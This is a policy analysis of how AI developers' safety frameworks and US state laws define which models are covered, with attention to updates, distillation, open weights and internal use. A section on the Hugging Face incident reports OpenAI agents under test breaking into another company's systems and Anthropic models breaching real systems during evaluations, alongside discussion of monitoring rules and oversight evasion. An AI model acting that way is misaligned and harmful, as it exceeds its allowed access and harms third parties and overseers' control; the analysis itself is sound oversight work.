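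In December, xAI widened its framework slightly. It adopted the definition in California's law, which begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of focusing on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also promised to review catastrophic risks such as "oversight evasion" before using a model extensively within the company.

In practice, xAI seems to have interpreted the broad wording broadly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes Grok 4.1 as an update to Grok 3 and Grok 4, but reports pre-deployment tests much like those for Grok 4. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for harmful manipulation, a risk the December framework did not list.

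| Version | Models covered | Numerical limits | Model cards from the period include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | "future models not currently in development" | Examples only | None |
| August 2025 | "AI models such as Grok" | Restricted questions; MASK | Grok 4, Grok 4.1 |
| December 2025 | "xAI's AI models, such as Grok" | The same two | Grok 4.20 |
| June 2026 | "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok" | None | Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 |

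### A full assessment once a year

The current version of xAI's framework took effect on 30 June 2026, and xAI modelled much of it on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI (2026) promises to carry out a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" for its frontier models at least once a year. xAI first identifies how its models could cause severe harm. It then studies each risk by testing the models, reviewing research and past incidents, and estimating how likely and how bad the harm would be. Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

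Between these rounds, xAI "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations" at points that "may include" the release of an updated model or a serious incident. This wording does not commit xAI to any testing when it updates a model.

Later in the same document, however, xAI writes that evaluations come before wider deployment and "are a precondition for release of our models for public use". Two readings would reconcile this with the yearly schedule.

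On the more natural reading, xAI does some evaluation of every model before its public release but runs a full assessment only once a year. It would still test a model released between full assessments, but could reuse the risk scenarios and estimates from the last one. Anthropic's old policy also had preliminary and full assessments, but its preliminary results could trigger a full assessment, while xAI's full assessment follows a yearly schedule. If a new model does surprisingly well on a test of dangerous capabilities, xAI says it "may" run another full assessment.

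The first reading seems better, because the precondition refers to "our models" without exempting updates, and xAI did evaluate Grok 4.6. On the other reading, the precondition applies only to new models, and xAI can release an updated model under the assessment of the model it updates. Grok 4.6 might then count as an update, since xAI calls Grok 4.5 the first release of a new family and says that Grok 4.6 "extends" it. In that case, evaluating Grok 4.6 was optional.

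Either way, a year is long compared with the time between xAI's releases. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are dated 29 days apart. If effective compute grew 9x a year, the rate Anthropic treats as ordinary progress, a model released just before the next full assessment would have nearly nine times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model. That is more than double the 4x limit in Anthropic's old rule.

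The June version also contains xAI's firmest promise so far, which is to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Unlike the precondition for public release, this would apply to a model that xAI trains and keeps for itself. But the framework has dropped both of its numerical limits, and xAI doesn't describe the "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" it refers to. The company promises to document the results of its assessments but doesn't commit to publishing them, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a yearly assessment has taken place.

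The word "frontier" is also new to the scope clause, and xAI doesn't define it. The clause names Grok as an example, so at least some Grok models count, but not necessarily all of them. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises a detailed model card for each of its frontier models. If it released a smaller Grok model without a card, it could now tell critics that the model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did over GPT-4.1. It could not have used that defence under the two previous versions.

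### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Between the start of the June framework and the end of August 2026, xAI published cards for two models, both of which include tests for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, doesn't mention the framework or give a release date, so the card alone doesn't show that xAI ran the tests before releasing the model. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, by which time the company was also using the name SpaceXAI.

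In the second card, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for its framework, and dual-use knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses. But no version of the framework since the draft has contained a numerical threshold for such knowledge. The only figures xAI has published are the draft's examples, and both models scored far above them.

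| Test | Example limit in the 2025 draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 83.2% | 90.1% |

These scores don't prove that Grok 4.6 would have broken the draft's rules. AI Lab Watch points out that the draft was ambiguous about whether its limits applied before or after safeguards, and xAI ran most of the Grok 4.6 biology tests with safeguards off. Some questions may also have changed format. But if 67.4% on the virology test is below the threshold, xAI must either have set that threshold at more than four times its original example or be using another measure that it hasn't published.

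xAI's conclusion was that Grok 4.6 would give "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". This may well be true, since a trained virologist needs less help. But the usual worry is about people without training, and the thresholds of several other developers, including Amazon, refer to non-experts. A novice with access to a model that scores about three times as high as the average expert on troubleshooting could benefit considerably, so xAI's statement leaves the more important question open.

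The case for releasing Grok 4.6 therefore depends mainly on its safeguards, and the test results are fairly good. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in xAI's own test sets, up from about 97% for Grok 4.5. It complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreak attempts, down from 0.73%. It did worse on StrongREJECT, another set of jailbreaks, complying with 3.9% compared with 1.5% for Grok 4.5. All of these compliance rates are under the old limit of 5%, although xAI used different questions for that limit.

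xAI's cyber results are harder to interpret without a threshold. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, the score rose from 35.2% to 39.8%. xAI considered the gains most useful to defenders, and wrote that outside evaluators with access to an unrestricted version had corroborated its results. But in the June framework xAI had also written that leading models could already provide "meaningful uplift" to people planning cyberattacks. In 2025 it had justified its light safeguards partly by its models' weakness in this area. The reader of the framework cannot tell what level of cyber ability would now make xAI hold a model back.

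Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI issued a revised version with corrected results for its cyber refusal test, its self-harm test and MASK. xAI was right to correct the card, but if evaluations are a precondition for release, errors in them matter more than errors in an ordinary product description. xAI's published record for these two models is still much better than its record for Grok 3 and Grok 4. The framework adds little to that record because it doesn't commit xAI to publishing the cards or set a standard for the results.

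### Cohere's business customers

Cohere, which sells language models to companies and governments, published its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* on 11 February 2025 and linked it to its Seoul commitments. Cohere limits the framework by use, because it judges each risk by how likely and severe the harm would be when a business uses the model. Despite the title, the framework doesn't define a frontier model or exclude any model for being too weak.

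Cohere illustrates this with four examples. For a model that summarises job applications, it rates the likelihood and severity of discrimination as high. For a model that writes code for a company's developers, it rates the likelihood and severity of security flaws as medium to high. It rates the likelihood that someone will use a model to write malware, or to produce stories involving child sexual abuse, as low "in enterprise contexts", although the harm could be very severe.

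Cohere gives the low ratings because employers usually control how staff use internal tools. This makes sense for an assistant inside a bank, where only authorised people can use it, the bank can check what they type, and anyone who asks for malware risks being dismissed. The approach also draws attention to harms that most safety frameworks ignore. A biased hiring tool can deny people jobs now, and a bank choosing a model probably cares more about leaked customer data than about weapons.

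However, the ratings depend on the customer's controls, which Cohere often can't check. In its private deployments, a customer runs the model on its own computers, and Cohere has no access to the data or the computing environment. When Cohere can see how customers use a model, it monitors for malicious requests and cuts off accounts that abuse the model. Otherwise, it works with customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring.

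Cohere also acknowledges that using the same models in a consumer chatbot "would result in a different risk profile", so the framework's conclusions hold only while the models stay in the setting for which Cohere made them.

### The regression test

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it has already launched. A regression is a drop in quality, such as more mistakes or more harmful text. Cohere calls the no-regression standard its bright line for deciding whether a model is acceptable. The chief scientist makes the final decision, with authority delegated by the chief executive.

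The rule applies to "every new significant model version". Cohere also hires outside security testers to try to break into the software containers in which it ships its models, but only for releases that it variously calls "significant" and "major", without defining either word. These penetration tests help prevent theft and leaks of customer data, but they don't measure how much a model could help an attacker who uses it normally.

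A regression test is useful for what it is. It can catch a new version that refuses fewer harmful requests, shows more bias or is easier to manipulate. But it can't detect a rise in dangerous ability, because a rise in ability looks like an improvement. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model with these made-up scores:

| Measure | Previous version | New version | Result of the regression test |
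|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 98% | No regression |
| Answers without measured bias | 95% | 96% | Improvement |
| Programming tasks solved | 50% | 65% | Improvement |
| Errors found in laboratory procedures | 25% | 50% | Improvement, or not measured |

The new version passes on every measure, even though it is twice as good at a skill that matters for making biological weapons. Its refusal rate hasn't changed, but an attacker who gets past its refusals will get much better help than before. If the developer doesn't test laboratory skills at all, the last row is missing and the new version still passes.

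Cohere's rule could have odd results in practice. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on an open-ended test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, down from 87.0% for Grok 4.5. If the rule applied to this test, the drop could count as a regression and delay the launch, while a rise of the same size would count in the model's favour.

Cohere could count a higher score on dangerous skills as a regression. But such skills tend to improve along with general ability, so nearly every better model would fail. If Cohere allowed small increases to avoid this, they would add up over several releases, because each model is compared only with the previous one. Cohere's existing safety measures have the same problem, since only "significant" regressions count. If each of ten versions refused one percentage point fewer harmful requests than the one before, a refusal rate of 98% would fall to 88%.

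A fixed limit would avoid both problems, because the developer would compare every version with the same level of danger. Capability thresholds work this way, but Cohere decided not to set any.

### Why Cohere sets catastrophic risks aside

Cohere's framework describes how other developers set thresholds for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or replicating without human control. Cohere considers these risks worth thinking about but doesn't build its own process around them. It says that studies of how likely such abilities are to cause real harm are immature and often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen. In its view, existing research on biological risks mostly covers access to information and leaves out the other steps an attacker would have to complete. That research also doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such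 as the internet.

When announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments have today. Its stated principle is to deal with risks that are "known, measured, or observable".

These were serious criticisms in early 2025. A high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that anybody could build a weapon, and a company with limited staff has good reason to test for problems its customers are certain to meet. Cohere also explained its position openly, which is more useful to a reader than a promise a company doesn't intend to keep.

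But the argument conflates measuring an ability with measuring the harm that follows from it. It is very difficult to estimate how many attacks a model would cause, but much easier to measure whether it can troubleshoot a virology experiment, which was already possible when Cohere published its framework. In the same month, xAI listed several such tests in its draft, with human expert scores on some of them. A company can use such a test as a warning sign without believing that it predicts an attack.

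Cohere could make the comparison it found lacking by running a threat simulation, provided that the group without the model can use the internet. This would be expensive, but a smaller developer could share the cost or start with a preliminary assessment like G42's.

Cohere's principle is also in some tension with its decision to leave out catastrophic abilities entirely. A company that deals with risks as they become measurable needs to check periodically which ones have. Cohere promises to review new research and update its framework, but it doesn't set a date or specify what evidence would change its position.

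### Command A+ and the enterprise premise

On 20 May 2026, Cohere released Command A+, which it described as its most powerful language model so far. The company wrote in *Introducing Command A+* (2026) that the model "surpasses every previous generation" in the Command series. That is a good result for the regression test, but it would be a reason to look more closely in a test of dangerous abilities.

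Cohere published the model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Cohere (2026) said this would give governments and regulated industries more control over their own systems and data. The argument is strong for a hospital or ministry that can't send its records to an outside company. But everyone else can download the weights too, without many of the controls behind Cohere's low risk ratings.

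| Control | Customer using Cohere's own service | Customer running the model privately | Anyone who downloads Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's usage policy, through a contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere can watch for abuse and close accounts | Yes | No | No |
| An employer controls who uses the model and how | Usually | Usually | Only if the user has such an employer |
| The model's trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the customer retrains it | Yes, until the user retrains it |

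In its documentation for Command A+, Cohere (2026) ties the usage policy to its commercial agreements with customers and lists the open release separately under the Apache licence. A person who downloads the weights has made no agreement with Cohere beyond that licence.

The model is also fairly easy to run. It has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion at a time, according to Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+*. Cohere advertises that it can run on two Nvidia H100 chips. This helps businesses that want to keep their data in-house, but it also means that misuse wouldn't require a large computing budget.

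Cohere's assumption of enterprise use therefore doesn't hold for Command A+, even if businesses are its main users and most people who download it have ordinary purposes. Cohere rated malware as unlikely because employers supervise their staff, but someone working alone with a downloaded model has no such supervision. Cohere's method judges harm in context, so an open release should get its own ratings. These would probably be higher than the ratings for a consumer chatbot, whose provider still controls access.

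Cohere could still argue that the marginal risk is low because other developers have already published equally capable models. To make that argument, Cohere would have to compare Command A+ with those models on dangerous abilities. It may have done so, but its framework doesn't require such tests, even before a release that Cohere can't withdraw.

The framework has no separate rule for models with published weights. Cohere labelled it version 1.0 and wrote that it would update the document as its practices developed. Its website still presented that version on 2 December 2026, almost 22 months later.

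## Updates, derived models and internal use

Cohere lost control of Command A+ when it published the weights. A model that stays on its developer's servers can also change after release, because the developer may train it further, make smaller or specialised versions, or connect it to new tools. Before release, the developer's staff may test and use the model for months. A scope clause that mentions only the first release covers neither this internal use nor the later changes.

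### Later versions of a released model

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all test new frontier models before release, and each has a separate rule for later versions.

| | What brings a later version into scope | Compared with | Who judges | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | An "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, or a significant change in how OpenAI offers the model | Not specified | OpenAI staff, with the Safety Advisory Group deciding doubtful cases | Not specified |
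| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A material gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks | The last version that had a full assessment | Google DeepMind | Origin, size, types of input and output, general benchmarks |
| Amazon | A "major" update that could meaningfully improve the model's abilities | The deployed model, by implication | Not specified | Not specified |

The word "unexpectedly" narrows OpenAI's rule. If OpenAI trains an update to be better at virology and it improves as much as the team planned, this wording doesn't cover the update because the increase, though significant, was expected. OpenAI's general rule would still cover it if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report deals with, so the extra wording seems meant to catch surprises. But somebody has to test an update to notice a surprise, and OpenAI doesn't specify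 any tests for updates it assumes are out of scope.

OpenAI's rule about changes in how it offers a model is more useful, because a model can become more dangerous without further training. For example, a model that could only give advice about a biological weapon might also be able to order the materials once OpenAI connects it to the internet. The rule applies when OpenAI enables fine-tuning, releases weights or adds significant features, if the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

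OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds a timetable for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. One reason it may skip the update is that it plans to release a more capable model within a month. But release plans can change, and by November 2026 OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If OpenAI skipped an update because of a release that it later postponed, the report on the older model would stay out of date.

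Google DeepMind has narrowed its rule for when a later version of a model needs a further risk assessment. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* required one if the later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, requires one only if the company also believes that the gain could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. A later version can therefore be much better and still not need a new assessment.

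The added condition is reasonable because some assessments would add little. If a model was very far from every threshold and an update makes it somewhat better at programming, a full assessment would probably only confirm what the company already knew. But Google DeepMind has to decide whether the result could matter before it runs the assessment, and it bases that decision on its earlier assessment. If it was wrong about how far the first version was from a threshold, it may also wrongly skip the next assessment.

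Google DeepMind is much clearer than the other two companies about the evidence it uses. After each round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), staff use general benchmarks to compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small gains eventually counts as a large one. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Because those tests are optional, a version with special training in biology might score almost the same on the general benchmarks and receive no further testing.

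*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticises it for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Version 3.1 also clarifies the argument over the "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind may now skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible internal body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. The exception is sensible because it assumes the worst about the model. A public release would be very hard to justify under it.

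Amazon promises to re-evaluate deployed models before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" makes testing more likely, since the rule can apply before Amazon has measured any gain. But the update must also be "major", a term Amazon doesn't define. A series of minor updates might never lead to a re-evaluation, because the rule applies to each update separately.

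### What a smaller model inherits

When a developer distils a large "teacher" model into a small "student", the student can learn whatever the teacher's answers contain. If many of them explain why a laboratory procedure failed, the student may become good at finding such faults. The student has fewer parameters and can't retain everything, so it will usually score lower than the teacher on broad tests. But it may keep a narrow skill almost intact, because such a skill needs only a small part of a model's capacity. The student also may not learn to refuse the requests the teacher refuses unless the developer includes refusals in the training examples.

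A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so it initially has all of the parent's knowledge, including information the parent would refuse to give. Further training for an unrelated purpose can weaken those refusals.

Amazon offered Nova Premier to customers as a teacher model. In Amazon's 2025 tests, outside experts rated the model's biology answers as mostly accurate, though they thought it should have refused many of the prompts. A student model trained on such answers could learn a good deal from them, but Amazon tested only the teacher, so the study doesn't show how much a student would retain.

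A model's size is a poor guide to its danger. METR notes that OpenAI gave both o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini a "medium" risk rating under its earlier framework, because both could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

If OpenAI has found that a model doesn't reach the High level, it will ordinarily add no safety measures for models derived from it by distillation, fine-tuning or quantization, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run.) This is reasonable for quantization and most distillation, because the new model is unlikely to be better than the old one at anything dangerous. It is less reasonable for fine-tuning, which can add knowledge that the original model never had. If the original was just below the High level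 in biology, a modest amount of extra training on virology could bring the new model up to that level.

OpenAI doesn't extend the exemption to models derived from a High model. It is safer to assume that a derived model has inherited the dangerous ability until tests show otherwise. OpenAI might reach the same conclusion under its general rule, or it might decide that the parent's Safeguards Report also covers the new model. Relying on the parent's report would be reasonable if both models had the same refusals, monitoring and access restrictions, but customers often want a small model because they can run it in more places, where those safeguards may not apply.

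It is also unclear what OpenAI compares a distilled model with when it looks for an increase in capability. Suppose a developer's large model scores 80 on a test of a dangerous skill, and its existing small model scores 40. The developer distils a new small model from the large one, and it scores 70. The new model shows no increase over the large model, but it is far more capable than the small model it replaces, and because it is cheap, many more people may use it.

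Google DeepMind says in its framework that it "may" apply its check for material gains to models that are not on the frontier, to see whether they need a full assessment. A small distilled model may therefore not get even that comparison.

### Publishing a model's weights

OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can bring an existing model back into scope. It also wants tests to match the access attackers would have, so its testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to publish the weights.

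If the model has reached the High level, OpenAI must show that malicious users can't cause severe harm with it. The framework suggests three ways to do this:

- The model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks.
- OpenAI monitors use and stops attackers in time.
- OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts.

None of these safeguards works well for published weights. Users can train away the refusals, and OpenAI cannot monitor how they use the model or choose who gets access. It is therefore hard to see how OpenAI could publish the weights of a High model under its normal rules.

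OpenAI allows itself to lower the requirements for its own model if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It can do this only if the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. It could hardly meet the last condition if both companies published their models' weights.

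Google DeepMind's security rules cover published weights. A model that has reached a threshold normally needs a certain level of protection against theft, but the company can accept the risk of going without that protection if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It gives no measure for weighing them. Its rule for later versions doesn't cover the release of an existing model's weights, because that rule depends on a gain in capability and publishing the weights doesn't change what the model can do.

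Amazon's framework has no rule for publishing weights. Amazon says its current safeguards include training that makes its models resilient to customers' malicious fine-tuning, which might reduce the danger from such fine-tuning. It promises to evaluate its safeguards before deployment, but doesn't specify that its testers will try to remove them by fine-tuning the model. If Amazon started to offer fine-tuning for an existing model, it would have to re-evaluate the model only if it considered the new service a major update.

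### Models built on another company's weights

When one company builds on another's published weights, the resulting model may fall outside both companies' frameworks. NVIDIA made some of its Nemotron models from Meta's Llama models. Meta's current framework covers models that Meta is developing, so it doesn't apply to NVIDIA's versions. NVIDIA's commitments for frontier models don't apply either, because NVIDIA says it is not developing any. Its general assessment process does cover Nemotron but has no capability thresholds.

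One could argue that Meta should be responsible, since it trained the original model and decided to publish it. Meta accepts part of this responsibility by promising to estimate how capable an attacker could make a model that it might release openly. If Meta does this well, its assessment covers much of what others will do with the weights.

However, Meta's testers can't anticipate every improvement others might make to its models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other groups may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than it does when assessing the risk. NVIDIA designs the leading AI chips and has its own research staff, so it may be able to improve a Llama model far more than the attackers Meta considered. Meta also can't test a derived model before someone builds it.

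NVIDIA is better placed than Meta to answer for whatever NVIDIA adds to a Llama model, because it knows what training data it used and can test the new model before release. The testing would not be very expensive. NVIDIA could run the same dangerous-capability tests on the Llama model and on the Nemotron model derived from it. If the scores were about the same, Nemotron would add little risk, because an attacker could already download Llama. If Nemotron did much better on laboratory or hacking tasks, NVIDIA would have created a new risk and should assess it fully.

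Amazon's framework could leave a similar gap because it covers frontier models "developed by Amazon". If Amazon fine-tuned another company's model and sold the result, it could plausibly claim that the other company had developed the model. Amazon could remove the doubt by adding models it has substantially modified, as Meta has done for its own.

### Internal use before release

Some risks begin when a company's own staff start to use a model. An employee could misuse it, or the model could evade the company's monitoring while it works on other AI systems. Frameworks differ a great deal in how they treat internal use.

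| Developer | Rule for a model that stays inside the company | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | The framework covers models meant for internal deployment | While Meta is developing the model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | The framework covers significant internal agents and requires some safeguards | Before large-scale internal use at the High level for cybersecurity; during development at the Critical level |
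| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Safeguards for models that reach the thresholds for automated research and misalignment | Before "high-risk" internal deployment |
| xAI, June 2026 | xAI proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Development and use, though only public release has evaluations as a stated precondition |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A published analysis if the risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Within 30 days of Anthropic's determination, so possibly after internal use has begun |
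| Amazon | Tests during training, but no clear duty to withhold the model from staff | Before public release, for the duty to withhold |
| Cohere | No separate rule | At launch |

METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks shows a similar divide. It found conditions for halting development, which can stop a model before deployment, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It found none in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI, although xAI has since promised to develop a model further only if the risks are acceptable.

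OpenAI's rule is among the more explicit. Its list of covered deployments includes any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including "significant agents deployed only internally". OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means its own frontier or the industry's. If it means the industry's, an agent could transform OpenAI's research without being covered, provided a rival already had a better one.

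OpenAI's required safeguards also vary by type of risk. At the High level for biology, it requires protection against misuse only before external deployment. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before using the model internally at large scale. For AI self-improvement, the guidelines at the High level require only security controls, although this is the ability that matters most inside the company. OpenAI describes a model at this level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Elsewhere in the framework, it mentions a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any High model, so it may do more than the guidelines require.

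*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, welcomes the new attention to misalignment during internal use, which the first version barely mentioned. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that they work. Without such a standard, the framework can apply to an internal agent and still leave OpenAI free to decide that almost any safeguard is enough.

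OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also applies to internal models "in some cases", but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Google DeepMind separates misuse from other risks. If a model reaches a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the company must add safeguards against misuse for external deployment but not for internal use. This assumes staff are unlikely to misuse the model, which may be fair for most employees. The company must still protect the weights from theft. If the model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, Google DeepMind must also have safeguards before high-risk internal deployment.

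Google DeepMind promises a full assessment before a model's first external deployment, and carries out its wider process "as appropriate" during development. It could therefore start using a model internally before establishing whether the model has reached the threshold. The company also says it may judge this threshold partly by how much its models are speeding up its own research. That is probably better evidence than a benchmark, but some of it will exist only after staff have used the model.

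### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI had released the model behind them. A rule that took effect at release, or when staff began using the model for ordinary work, would have come too late. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

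Testing a model that is good at hacking can itself be dangerous, because testers give the model tools, weaken its refusals and encourage it to attack something. Developers, however, usually treat testing as a way to find dangers before a model can do any harm.

OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every use of a model with tools. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced broader rules:

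- The monitoring that OpenAI requires for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol also applies to evaluations of those models that involve tools.
- If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
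- The strictest security requirements apply to work with Astra or cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work.

In November, OpenAI went further and wrote that it now monitors all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It says training should take place without live internet access.

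This scope is much wider than that of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI no longer has to predict that an internal agent will be a substantial advance before monitoring it, so underestimating a model matters less. But the new rules still depend on what OpenAI considers a frontier model. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which leaves open who will decide whether a model can leave the research stage. Until OpenAI puts these rules into a new framework, it can change them more easily than it could change a formal commitment.

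ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or evaluate AI models. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements make it easier to check whether OpenAI is applying its rules during training, although the announcement doesn't give the evaluators power to stop a run. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI. The same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

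Other developers' written rules have changed less. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's second framework and xAI's June version all date from before the incident. Anthropic's pause in November concerns the general release of new models, not their internal use. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 doesn't require deployment safeguards for further development, even if a model has reached the framework's threshold for automated research. It does require security measures, but describes them as protecting the weights against theft or tampering. They were not designed for a model that attacks another company's systems during a test, though Google DeepMind may well have separate controls for that.

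## How laws define the covered models

Developers wrote all the scope clauses described so far and can narrow them at any time, but they can't change the definitions set by lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The three states define covered models mainly by training compute. The EU combines a compute figure with a comparison to the most advanced models.

### California's two lines

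California's SB 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, a general-purpose design and a wide range of possible uses. A specialised protein-design tool therefore doesn't count as a foundation model, however much compute its training used.

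The developer has to include in the total the compute it uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model, though neither phase would have been enough alone. A model can also pass the threshold after release if the developer keeps training it.

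The other threshold applies to the company. A "large frontier developer" has trained a frontier model, or started to, and together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that applies to its frontier models. It can't exempt a model on the grounds that a rival has a better one or that it considers the release experimental.

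California's law requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and internal use. But the state doesn't set the thresholds or specify the tests, so a company could choose high thresholds and give most models only a preliminary assessment. The law widens the set of covered models more than it strengthens developers' commitments. It also makes those commitments enforceable, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and faces civil penalties if it breaks the law.

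A frontier developer with less revenue doesn't need a framework. It must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

California's rule on updates is looser. When a large developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer decides what counts and must explain in its published framework how it does so. Amazon's promise to re-evaluate models before "major" updates, for example, would need more explanation.

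These reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office keeps the summaries confidential. A company that made few assessments would have little to send, but its framework must explain how it assesses internal use, and the company must follow it.

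California also addresses marginal risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't discount a danger because a rival's model already provides the same help.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different scope. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes two kinds of frontier model in that version:

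- A model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute to train.
- A model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

The original version of New York's frontier AI law had no revenue test. It covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

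New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended version uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and drops the rule on distilled models (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The change also affects new companies. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and spent $200 million on training a frontier model, but sold almost nothing, would have been a large developer under New York's original test. It isn't one under the amended test, so it doesn't need a framework.

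Illinois also adopted the two thresholds in SB 315. The table shows where the three laws differ. Its Illinois entries come from the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework duty from 2028 |
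| Location of the model | No separate limit in the definition | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another that the developer chooses | Three months, or another that the state agrees to | Three months, or another that the state agrees to |
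| Check on large developers | Civil penalties | Registration, with a public list; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Registration, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

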